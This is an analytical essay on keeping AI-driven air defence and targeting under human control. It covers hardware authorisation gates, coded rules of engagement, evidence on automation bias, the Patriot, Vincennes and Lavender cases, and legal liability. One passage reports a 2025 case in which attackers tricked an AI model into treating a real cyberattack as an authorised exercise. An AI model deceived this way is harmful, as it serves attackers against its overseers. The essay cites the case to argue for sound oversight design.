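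The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated fact sheet, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Michael Weber of the same laboratory says that flying a working aircraft into the ground causes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The system moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the navy's Super Hornets and Growlers are next. The count of saves has no comparison group and comes from an organisation that helped build the system. But the system records every activation, so investigators can examine each save. The record is good evidence that a simple backup can be trusted to handle one well-defined danger.

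Hobbs and colleagues also point out that a more complex main controller does not make the safety mechanism harder to verify, and that engineers do not have to repeat that verification whenever the main controller changes. This would only partly help with a drone classifier that engineers retrain every month. The illustrative gate's checks on place and time would remain valid after retraining, but its checks on target type and confidence use the classifier's output and would need new tests.

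Auto GCAS also had an easier task than a weapon's gate, because the ground stays where the map shows it and pulling up is nearly always safe. When a supporting part fails, Auto GCAS does not intervene and the pilot keeps flying. A weapon's gate that fails has to block launches, because letting them through would leave the AI model in charge. Pilots trusted Auto GCAS more because they could turn it off. An operator should always be able to turn off the battery, but turning off its gate would remove every limit at once, so the right to turn off the gate belongs with whoever may change the limits.

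Recent research applies run-time assurance to more than preventing collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a command would still let a vehicle finish its route, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. An equivalent check at the battery would confirm that a launch leaves enough interceptors for the rest of the night.

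### Gates outside the model

Burak Oktenli argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that US policy requires human judgement over the use of force but does not supply a mechanism to guarantee it. If a system acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can intervene, the commander is answerable for a decision they never made. Oktenli proposes that a mechanism outside the AI model, preferably anchored in hardware, should enforce permission to act. Before a high-stakes action, the system would hold for a limited time and abort if authorisation did not arrive. Its degree of autonomy would also depend on the stakes, so it might reposition a sensor by itself but need a person's approval for a strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

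The argument for putting the gate outside the model is strong. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that attackers had tricked its model into treating a real cyberattack as an authorised defensive exercise. A gate that accepts only a signed order and a few measured values takes no conversational input, so it can't be tricked in this way. It still depends on those values being correct, so the sensors and clocks that supply them also need protection.

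Grading autonomy by the stakes works well for actions that are clearly minor or clearly grave. The Modern War Institute essay also warns that many harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, which a gate that checks each step separately will miss. At the illustrative battery, if each of ten shots has a 1% chance of injuring someone, the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 10%. If the commander would not accept that risk for the whole night, the order needs a cumulative limit as well as a limit per shot.

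### Mission plans as legal instruments

Blycha and colleagues go further, proposing that the gate run the orders themselves. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) turns the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and each mission plan into legal instruments that software can evaluate. A planner writes the plan in the usual military format and pairs its paragraphs with coded rules. Each rule gives a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and the notice it requires. When the officer approves the plan, it takes legal effect and loads into the system, which records that officer as the person who set its limits.

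The worked example is a fictional rescue drone searching in the mountains, where it is likely to lose its radio link. Before launch, the rules the drone will need are loaded onto a dedicated chip, which checks each manoeuvre and blocks any outside the plan. Other rules run on a central system that checks the drone's records after the drone reconnects. If a commander cancels the mission while the drone is out of contact, the cancellation takes effect only when the link returns. Until then, the limits already in the plan, such as area and time, still bound the drone's authority.

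For graver decisions, AULA can require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer, each through an independently run system. It can also send a proposed act to a person, whose approval covers only that act. If too many requests arrive for anyone to consider properly, AULA can narrow the machine's authority or require a second approver. A learning component may learn from past human decisions, but it can only tighten the limits or request more approvals. This rule is useful for any adaptive gate, because a mistake by the learning component cannot authorise a shot that the orders forbid.

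It is still unclear whether the architecture would work for weapons. The rescue drone is unarmed, and the proposal leaves lethal systems to a later paper. It also leaves measuring its effects to future simulations. The proposal concedes that coded rules do not constrain anything their drafter forgot to cover. For example, an order for the illustrative battery might cover target, place and time but not the risk that hot wreckage will set dry fields on fire.

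AULA relies partly on layers of safeguards, whose value depends on how independently they fail. Suppose each of three checks misses one wrongful shot in ten. Together they miss one in a thousand if their failures are independent, but they may still miss one in ten if all three rely on the same mistaken radar track. For this reason, Blycha and colleagues would spread the checks across different methods, models and organisations. For the battery, a second sensor of a different kind would probably help more than another set of rules.

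### What can and cannot be coded

Limits on area, time, number of launches and protected objects are the easiest to code, because the gate only has to compare a measurement with a number, a boundary or a list. They still need maintenance. A list of hospitals from last month will not include a clinic that opened yesterday, so the gate cannot protect that clinic until someone adds it.

Rules of engagement mix limits that software can check directly with terms that can't be measured directly. For example, an order might be worded, "Engage drones approaching the base with hostile intent, except over the village." The village can be marked on a map, and radar can measure whether a drone is approaching. The software has no direct measure of hostile intent. It could look for a drone that has no flight plan, gives no identification signal and is heading for the runway, but a teenager's lost hobby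 drone might meet all three conditions. Coding the order therefore replaces a judgement about intent with a test of how an object behaves, and the commander needs to know this before signing.

Proportionality is harder still. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes that software compare many courses of action in simulation. People would choose the ethical measures before the simulation and select from the resulting options after it. Akay and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to weigh expected casualties against military effect, and they leave to the commander any principle they cannot turn into an acceptable measure.

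The method weights each remaining measure by how much it varies across scenarios. If casualties are high in every scenario, they receive less weight, on the reasoning that they contribute less to the decision. This can make sense for choosing among attacks with equally high casualties, but it would be a serious mistake for deciding whether to attack at all, because high casualties in every option may be the best reason to reject them all. The commander would have to make that decision separately, using the absolute casualty figures.

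Recognising surrender or doubtful civilian status depends on context that sensors often miss. Someone who raises both hands, drops a weapon or stops moving may be surrendering, but each of these can also mean something else. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about their status. A designer can program the system to hold fire in such cases, but the software must still identify them. A classifier can assign 97% confidence to a wrong answer when it encounters something unlike its training data.

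AULA partly addresses this by having an evaluator compare a proposed act with a standard written in ordinary language. But if the evaluator is a learned model, the check depends on the same kind of judgement it was meant to constrain. It is more reliable to code a narrower limit that removes the need for the difficult judgement. A battery that may never target people does not have to recognise surrender, and one that may not fire near a village needs fewer judgements about harm there. Such limits also rule out some lawful shots, which the force will sometimes badly need.

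### When holding fire costs lives

Holding fire by default suits a planned strike, because a commander who waits usually loses an opportunity and can look for another. In air defence, the drone keeps coming, and people on the base may die if the illustrative gate wrongly holds fire. This is the most serious objection to fail-safe defaults for defensive weapons, and the Modern War Institute essay, which recommends aborting when authorisation is late, does not answer it.

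Designers of other machines face a milder version of this problem. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, which must rarely intervene without need, with lift doors, which must rarely fail to detect a person in the way. False alarms are acceptable in lift doors because people can nearly always take the stairs. A battery may have no such fallback, so its designers have to keep both kinds of error low and decide how to trade one against the other.

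Suppose a wrong shot would kill L people and an unengaged drone would kill H on average. If only lives count, firing is better only when the probability that the object is hostile is above L ÷ (L + H). With four people in a light aircraft and one expected death from a drone, that threshold is 80%. If the drone is heading for a full barracks and would kill 12, the threshold drops to 25%. The battery would then be shooting at objects that are probably not hostile, which the duties to distinguish and verify targets do not allow, however many people are in the barracks. The law therefore sets a minimum that the arithmetic cannot lower. Above that minimum, the arithmetic is a good reason not to demand near-certainty. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% could let through many more real drones, even though it might look more responsible.

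The reason for a hold also matters, because it determines what the delay protects. A hold on an object that may be a light aircraft protects the people on board. But if everyone agrees that the object is an attacking drone, and the gate holds because the order expired ten seconds ago, the delay protects only the commander's right to decide. That right is still worth protecting, because an expiry time that stopped applying whenever an attack began would not limit the system's authority. Designers can make such holds rare by having the system warn the commander an hour before an order expires, allowing headquarters to name a deputy with the right to renew it, and allowing the commander to sign a narrow emergency permission in advance.

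Designers can also reduce the harm caused by the remaining holds. When the gate blocks a launch, it can immediately alert the operator, show the reason and the seconds left, and list any lawful alternatives, such as a second battery with a clear line of fire away from the village. The shelter alarm should sound as soon as the radar detects something approaching, without waiting for these steps, since sending people to a shelter because of a flock of geese does far less harm than firing at a light aircraft.

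## When a human approval is a real decision

An authorisation gate can confirm that an operator approved a launch, but not that the operator made a real decision, because it accepts the same signal from someone who has studied the camera picture and someone who presses the button out of habit. Armed forces nevertheless present human approval as a main safeguard. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, who wrote in March that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Both statements can be true only if a person can still judge a target in the seconds available.

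### What a real approval requires

An approval is a real decision if the person giving it has enough time, information that does not come from the software, the competence to judge that information and the freedom to refuse, and if a refusal takes effect. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on AI in medicine, lists much the same requirements for doctors: knowledge, authority, time, information and independence. It draws on the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override or interrupt it, and that organisations using the system choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act exempts purely military systems, but the same requirements make sense for a weapon.

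At the illustrative battery, each condition can fail while the others hold. An operator with plenty of time but no camera can only reread the software's recommendation. Another may have a good camera but never have seen a glider on it. Freedom to refuse is easy to overlook because the operator may have a formal right to say no. But the same operator may expect little blame for a wrong shot that the software recommended and a great deal for a refusal that let a drone reach the barracks. A veto is useless if it arrives too late for the interceptor to break off. This is why Bode warns that adding a person at the end of an automated process may create only the appearance of control.

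### How many drones one operator can judge

The battery's drones take 120 seconds to fly from 8 km to 2 km. Suppose the radar needs 20 seconds to build a reliable track, and the base has bought cheap interceptors that fly at only 50 metres per second, so they need 40 seconds to reach the 2 km line. That leaves 120 − 20 − 40 = 60 seconds for decisions. If an operator needs 15 seconds to judge each drone, one operator can handle four.

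A raid of twelve drones therefore needs either three operators, one approval for the whole group, or permission given in advance. Three operators would have to divide the drones among themselves without overlap, and each would need a separate camera. A raid of 40 would need ten operators, which few bases could keep on shift every night.

With a group approval, one operator makes a single decision about all twelve. This works well if the drones are flying in formation and the operator can see that they belong together. But if the software has wrongly included a light aircraft in the group, the approval covers that too. An operator who tries to look at every object has only five seconds for each. With advance permission, the operator makes no decision during the raid unless they veto a shot.

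Better equipment can also give operators more time to decide. At 200 metres per second, the faster interceptors in the earlier example would reach the 2 km line in 10 seconds, leaving 90 seconds for decisions, enough for six drones per operator. Each extra kilometre of detection range adds 20 seconds. Spending on radar or interceptors may therefore improve human control more than spending on the operator's screen.

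These figures are generous because they assume that the operator starts at once, never looks at a drone twice and needs no time for repeat shots. Haste also affects the quality of each judgement. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people had two, five or ten seconds to decide whether two faces matched before seeing an automated system's answer. The less time people had, the more they relied on the system. The battery's operator looks at drones rather than faces, but has a similar task of comparing a brief image with a machine's label.

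### What a check is worth

Suppose over a long campaign the software flags 1,000 tracks as hostile, and 100 of the flags are wrong. Without a reviewer, the battery would shoot at all 1,000 objects. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong flags approves 20 wrong shots, but if the reviewer rejects 5% of the 900 correct flags, 45 hostile drones get past. A deferential reviewer who catches 10% of the wrong flags and rejects 1% of the correct ones approves 90 wrong shots and lets 9 hostile drones past.

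The careful reviewer prevents 70 more wrong shots but misses 36 more drones. Whether that is better overall depends on what the software wrongly flags. If each missed drone killed one person on average, the extra misses would mean 36 deaths. Preventing the 70 wrong shots would save 280 lives if every wrong flag were a light aircraft with four people aboard, but only 70 interceptors if they were all geese. A unit therefore needs to know what its software wrongly flags as drones before it can decide how sceptical its operators should be.

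As the software improves, careful review prevents fewer wrong shots for each hostile drone it lets through. If only 10 of the 1,000 flags are wrong, the careful reviewer prevents 8 wrong shots but rejects correct flags on about 50 hostile drones, or roughly six for every wrong shot prevented. Aghion and Tirole's model also implies that checking loses value as the software improves, but in this example checking also does harm by rejecting correct flags. The best response is probably to check selectively. Operators could spend their time on slow, high or isolated tracks that might be light aircraft, and rely on permission given in advance for dense formations of small, fast objects.

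### What experiments have found

The deferential reviewer shows automation bias. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice despite having evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Legal and ethical writers on military AI have worried mostly about automation bias, but experiments with military personnel have had more mixed results.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. People had 7 or 10 seconds to judge an aircraft whose distinguishing features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time, those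 with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. A little knowledge of AI may increase reliance on it, although the differences are small. Participants had identified only about half of the practice aircraft correctly, no better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answers.

Deference was much stronger in two simulated drone-strike experiments, with 135 and 423 people, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images, each for about two-thirds of a second, with symbols for enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to recall which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their judgement in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy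 in those cases fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. The participants were not a military sample, and the task did not resemble real targeting. The experiments do show people deferring when they are unsure and cannot check.

In a later test, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country study. In the easier rounds, where a close look could settle the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser, whether an AI or a person, had been extensively tested, which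 is a sensible basis for trust. But the study cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference, and the public sample dates from 2022, when fewer people had used AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of the trials analysed, about the same rate as the public. This figure probably overstates aversion to AI advice, because the analysis seems to include trials in which a cadet's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change. Four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each would produce about 524 trials with advice. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly all of these.

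Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with a replica of an AI system used in military targeting. According to its abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), the 2,015 military personnel who took part showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), by one of the researchers, adds that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, but the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information.

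Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is a single study. The comparison, as described, shows that participants did not trust software more than officers, but not how many wrong recommendations they would have caught from either. Closing the gap helps only if the recommendations are sound, because the extra detail could also make people more willing to approve bad strikes.

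Software made no detectable difference in an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. In the experiment, 81 trainee officers watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and chose whether to shoot or hold fire. Some films carried correct or incorrect labels like those of object-recognition software. In one set of films, the trainees made more mistakes when the stranger held a camera rather than a rifle, and correct labels did not significantly help. The trainees knew that the labels could be wrong, and they could see the stranger for themselves. A longer report by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, limits the finding to fairly simple scenes in which people trust their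 own eyes. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

Judgements about values may be easier to sway. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, and then choose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48% changed their answer, with almost no difference between robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 93% of those who had changed their answer changed it again. Every group received advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer only because the researchers asked again. Still, the result is a reason for caution about software that recommends how much civilian harm a commander should accept when setting delegation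 limits.

These findings are compatible, because people deferred most when they could not check the answer, as in Holbrook's experiments, and ignored the software when they could see for themselves, as in the Australian films. An operator at the illustrative battery who sees only a symbol on a radar screen cannot check the software's answer, while one with a clear camera picture is better able to.

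Fatigue could matter too. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, automatic cues did not improve alert participants' performance, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. None of these experiments tested people under real attack after months of using nearly faultless software, when deference might be strongest.

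### Patriot, Vincennes and Lavender

Several of the conditions failed together in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in units that routinely defaulted to the automatic settings. The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and so would have threatened the battery itself.

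The crew approved the shot with about a minute to decide and almost no independent information. They lacked a direct data link to their headquarters, and the Tornado's transponder did not answer the battery's signal. The board also found that crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

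The opposite happened aboard the USS Vincennes, where the system had the correct data and the people got it wrong. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that output. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower account, in which recorded data showed an aircraft climbing along a commercial route and sending a civilian code, while members of the crew reported a descending F-14 fighter.

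The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide, far longer than the Patriot crew had, but he was also fighting Iranian gunboats. According to the investigators, stress and the expectation of an attack led some of the crew to misread their instruments. This differs from algorithm aversion because the crew seem to have misread the system rather than distrusted it. The investigation recommended an option to show altitude on the ship's large display. An automatic warning that the aircraft was climbing might have helped, but requiring human approval would not have, because people were already making the decision.

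Lavender is Israeli software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Citing six unnamed intelligence officers, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in April 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, that about 10% of its identifications were wrong, and that operators often spent about 20 seconds on each. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, treats these figures as disputed and gives the Israeli military's reply. The military acknowledged Lavender but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence, said its systems support human analysis rather than replace it, and rejected the reported figures as baseless.

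An article in *JUSTICE* states that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force in the Israeli military, though it also lists automation bias as a challenge. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that the Israeli military's use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence level commanders had agreed to accept. No official inquiry has settled the matter. Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender could in principle pass a weapons review, and that the problem is more how the military used it.

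Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. At 200 seconds each, ten people working eight hours a day would finish in less than four weeks. A list of names does not usually impose a deadline of a minute or two, as drones in the air do, so if reviews really did last 20 seconds, someone had chosen that pace. An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, and even 1% would mean 370.

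Even if a reviewer checks each name properly, someone still needs to decide how many attacks to carry out. Shereshevsky points out that humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. A reviewer could correctly judge whether each target is lawful without anyone deciding whether to carry out so many attacks. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany consider stricter rules for attacks that rely on such software, such as presuming an attack unlawful if civilian harm would exceed a fixed threshold. A simpler partial remedy would be to require a senior commander to approve the total number of attacks as well as each one.

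### Remedies and their costs

The most obvious remedy is a second reviewer. The table applies the earlier figures to pairs of reviewers who judge independently, again for 100 wrong flags and 900 correct ones.

| Reviewers | Wrong shots | Hostile drones missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| One deferential | 90 | 9 |
| One careful | 20 | 45 |
| Two deferential, either can block a shot | 81 | 18 |
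| Two careful, either can block a shot | 4 | 88 |
| Two careful, blocking a shot takes both | 36 | 2 |

Adding a second deferential reviewer achieves very little. A second careful reviewer can nearly eliminate wrong shots, but almost doubles the number of missed drones. The rule for settling disagreements between the two reviewers matters as much as having a second one, and it should depend on whether a wrong shot or a missed drone would be worse.

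The table also overstates how well the pairs perform, because two people who look at the same screen seldom judge independently. An air traffic controller who knows which aircraft are due would be more useful as a second reviewer. In a fast raid, having two operators check each drone in turn would halve the number they could handle. The Cove's proposal to require a second authority only above a set threshold, such as a level of expected civilian harm, limits the delay to the cases that most justify it.

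A unit can also require people to think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or showing the AI's advice only on request, and cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. Yet their participants had committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. Recording a first opinion does little good if the person has no evidence to support it. At the illustrative battery, a better check would be to show the camera picture before the software's label and ask about something the operator can see, such as whether the object has a cockpit. This would take several of the 15 seconds, so it is better suited to doubtful tracks than to routine use on every track.

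Explanations help less reliably. More detail removed the gap between software and human officers in the Israeli experiments, but Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely. The Cove proposes a spoken routine for AI-recommended strikes. The operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each. A legal officer then asks five questions. The first, which tests directly for independent information, is whether the force can identify the target as lawful without relying on the AI. Reading out a confidence score of 94% is not such a test, and may only make the recommendation sound firmer. The routine is designed for approvals that allow about 90 seconds, so the battery's crew could use it when setting the night's limits but not for each drone.

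A unit can find out whether operators are really checking by giving them test targets with planted errors, because it knows the right answer to each one. It can't learn this from a count of vetoes alone. *The extended hollowed mind*, a paper on knowledge and learning in the age of AI, proposes measuring how often people correct planted errors and how long they spend verifying.

A test with ten planted errors would be enough to distinguish the two reviewers in the example. With a pass mark of five, the careful reviewer would fail less than 1% of the time, and the deferential reviewer would pass less than 1% of the time. The test must also include genuine threats, or an operator could pass by rejecting everything. It is safest to run the test in a simulator, or on a quiet night with the launcher disconnected, because an operator who suspects a test during a raid may ignore a real drone.

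Skill at a task only partly protects people from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research that found more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators therefore need more practice in catching the software's mistakes as it improves.

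That practice should cover the specific mistakes the software makes. A general warning that the software may be wrong could lead people to ignore it, as may have happened with the Australian trainees. Operators at the battery would learn more from recordings of gliders, geese and friendly drones that the software had misidentified, played at the speed of a raid. A short introductory course on AI might backfire if Horowitz and Kahn's curve holds for operators, since people with a moderate background in AI relied on it most.

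Commanders have to tolerate some mistaken refusals. The careful reviewer in the example rejects 125 flags, and 45 of them are rejected wrongly. If a commander punished every mistake, the reviewer would soon start deferring to the system. Judging a refusal by what the operator could have known at the time is fairer, but it requires a record of what was on the screen.

Some raids will leave too little time for any of this. If 40 drones arrive together and one operator has a minute, pressing "approve" 40 times puts the operator's name on decisions that nobody has made. It would be better to run the battery openly as an autonomous system within narrow limits, with the operator watching for a reason to stop it. The record would then show that the base commander made the real decision, when there was still time to think.

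## Who is responsible when an autonomous system does unlawful harm

A base commander who made the real decision is not necessarily guilty of a crime if the battery then kills the wrong people. The conditions for liability differ between criminal cases, civil cases and claims between states, and some deaths do not meet the conditions for any of the three.

Suppose the illustrative airbase is in a country at war. At 04:00 a relief organisation's helicopter, marked with red crosses, is carrying a patient to a nearby hospital. The battery's software labels it a small drone with 97% confidence. The authorisation gate relies on that label, and the launch meets the other conditions, so the gate permits it. The operator sees only a symbol on the radar screen and does not veto the shot. All four people aboard die. The relief organisation had sent notice of the flight three hours earlier, but nobody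 at the base had read it or entered it in the air traffic feed that the crew uses.

Humanitarian law protects medical aircraft, but not every mistaken attack on one is unlawful. Reading the notice was a feasible precaution, so the shot was probably unlawful, even though the battery stayed within its limits as the gate measured them.

### The operator's intent

Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that not all violations of the rules of armed conflict are war crimes. A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the accused must normally have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at medical transport displaying the proper emblem. The operator believed the helicopter was a drone,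 so this crime does not apply.

Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is a lower standard than intent. The Rome Statute leaves little room for it, but the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that a reckless attack on civilians could count as wilful, so the outcome can depend on which court hears the case. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that an attack nobody intended may still be criminal if recklessness led to it.

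Prosecutors rarely have direct evidence of what someone was thinking. Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, explains that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, although failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. One unread notice is weak evidence, but if the crew had ignored such notices for a month after a warning, the evidence would be much stronger.

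The answer also changes if the operator saw the aircraft's red crosses on camera and had time to stop the interceptor. If the battery fires only on approval, an operator who approves that shot has attacked a medical aircraft. If it fires unless someone vetoes it, the operator has only failed to act, and a prosecutor must show that the operator had a legal duty to intervene. The unit's orders should state that duty explicitly, or the operator of a more automated battery may be harder to convict for the same choice.

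### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent and, where necessary, suppress and report breaches by people under their control. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve a superior who knew of it, or had information that should have alerted them to it, and did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or suppress it.

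Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a similar idea a basis for criminal liability. A commander is liable for a crime within the court's jurisdiction if forces under the commander's effective control committed it as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly. Liability also requires that the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing the crime or about to commit it, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, repress it or refer it for prosecution.

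Command responsibility does not cover the helicopter case because no subordinate committed a crime. The operator lacked the required intent, and software has no intent. A court could try to treat the battery as a subordinate, but it would then have to decide what counts as a crime when the subordinate cannot know what it is doing. The commander's duties would also be hard to apply, because a commander can take a faulty battery out of service but cannot punish it.

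Command responsibility applies as usual when a person uses the machine to commit a crime. If an operator had deliberately let the battery fire on medical helicopters twice that week, and the base commander had read the reports and done nothing, the commander could be liable for the next attack.

Assaad and Dorsey maintain that command responsibility persists whatever the degree of autonomy. They are right about a commander's duties to verify targets and weigh civilian harm, but convicting a commander under that doctrine still requires a crime by a subordinate, and the helicopter case has none. A prosecutor would do better to examine the base commander's own conduct. If test reports had shown that the software often mistook helicopters for drones, and the commander cleared it anyway without arranging another check, the commander might be directly liable for recklessness, even without a guilty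 subordinate.

### The state

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible in law. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict liable to pay compensation, where appropriate, for violating the rules. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which binds the United States, has much the same rule. Nobody has to prove that any individual was guilty. In the helicopter case, it is enough that the base had the notice and its staff did not use it.

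Collecting compensation is much harder, because foreign states are usually immune from such claims in national courts, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. Iran took the United States to that court in 1989 over Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, nearly eight years after the shootdown. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families but did not admit legal liability.

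### The supplier

The families might also sue the company that made the classifier for defective design. In the United States they would face the government-contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine helicopter co-pilot had drowned after a crash at sea, and his father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

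These conditions are easier to apply to a hatch than to a trained model. A drawing specifies which way a hatch opens, but a contract for a classifier might specify only an error rate. If so, the supplier chose the training images and the method, and a court could find that the government never approved the feature that caused the mistake. The duty to warn also covers only dangers the supplier knew about. A company loses the defence if it tests its classifier on helicopters and conceals a fault it finds, but if it never runs the test, it has no known fault to disclose. The buyer should therefore require specific tests in the contract.

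Even a supplier without this defence may escape liability for harm done in combat. Families of the people killed on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies involved in the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992, relying on an exception in US law for the military's combatant activities in time of war.

### Which facts change the answer

The table applies the four routes to the helicopter case. Each row after the first changes only the fact stated. The assessments are illustrative, and courts in different countries could disagree.

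| Fact | Operator | Base commander | State | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | No war crime | No war crime, though perhaps discipline over the unread notice | Probably responsible | Defence depends on how precisely the government specified the design |
| Nobody sent a notice, and every sensor showed a drone | No war crime | No war crime | Probably not responsible | Same |
| Operator saw the red crosses and could have stopped the shot | Probably a war crime | Liable only if the commander knew or should have known and failed to act | Responsible | Same |
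| Commander knew that the software often mistook helicopters for drones | No war crime | Possibly liable for recklessness | Responsible | Same |
| Supplier knew of the fault and concealed it | No war crime | No war crime | Probably responsible, because of the unread notice | Loses the contractor defence, but the combat exception may still apply |

In the first row the state is probably responsible, but no individual has committed a war crime. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether this result is a serious moral failure or an ordinary feature of accidents.

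### The accountability gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can control it and know enough to foresee what it will do. A machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. It would then be unjust to hold either of them responsible, but otherwise nobody would be accountable for the harm.

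In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons, considering whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible. The programmer may have disclosed the risk that the machine would attack the wrong target, and cannot control what it later learns to do. It is unfair to blame the officer for the machine's choices if the officer could neither predict nor control them. The machine cannot be meaningfully punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a just war requires someone to be justly responsible for deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

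The argument is strongest for weapons that keep learning in the field. The illustrative battery, by contrast, runs a fixed version of its classifier within set limits, and engineers can estimate how often it will mistake a light aircraft for a drone. The base commander can foresee that it will eventually misidentify an aircraft, even though nobody can foresee which one.

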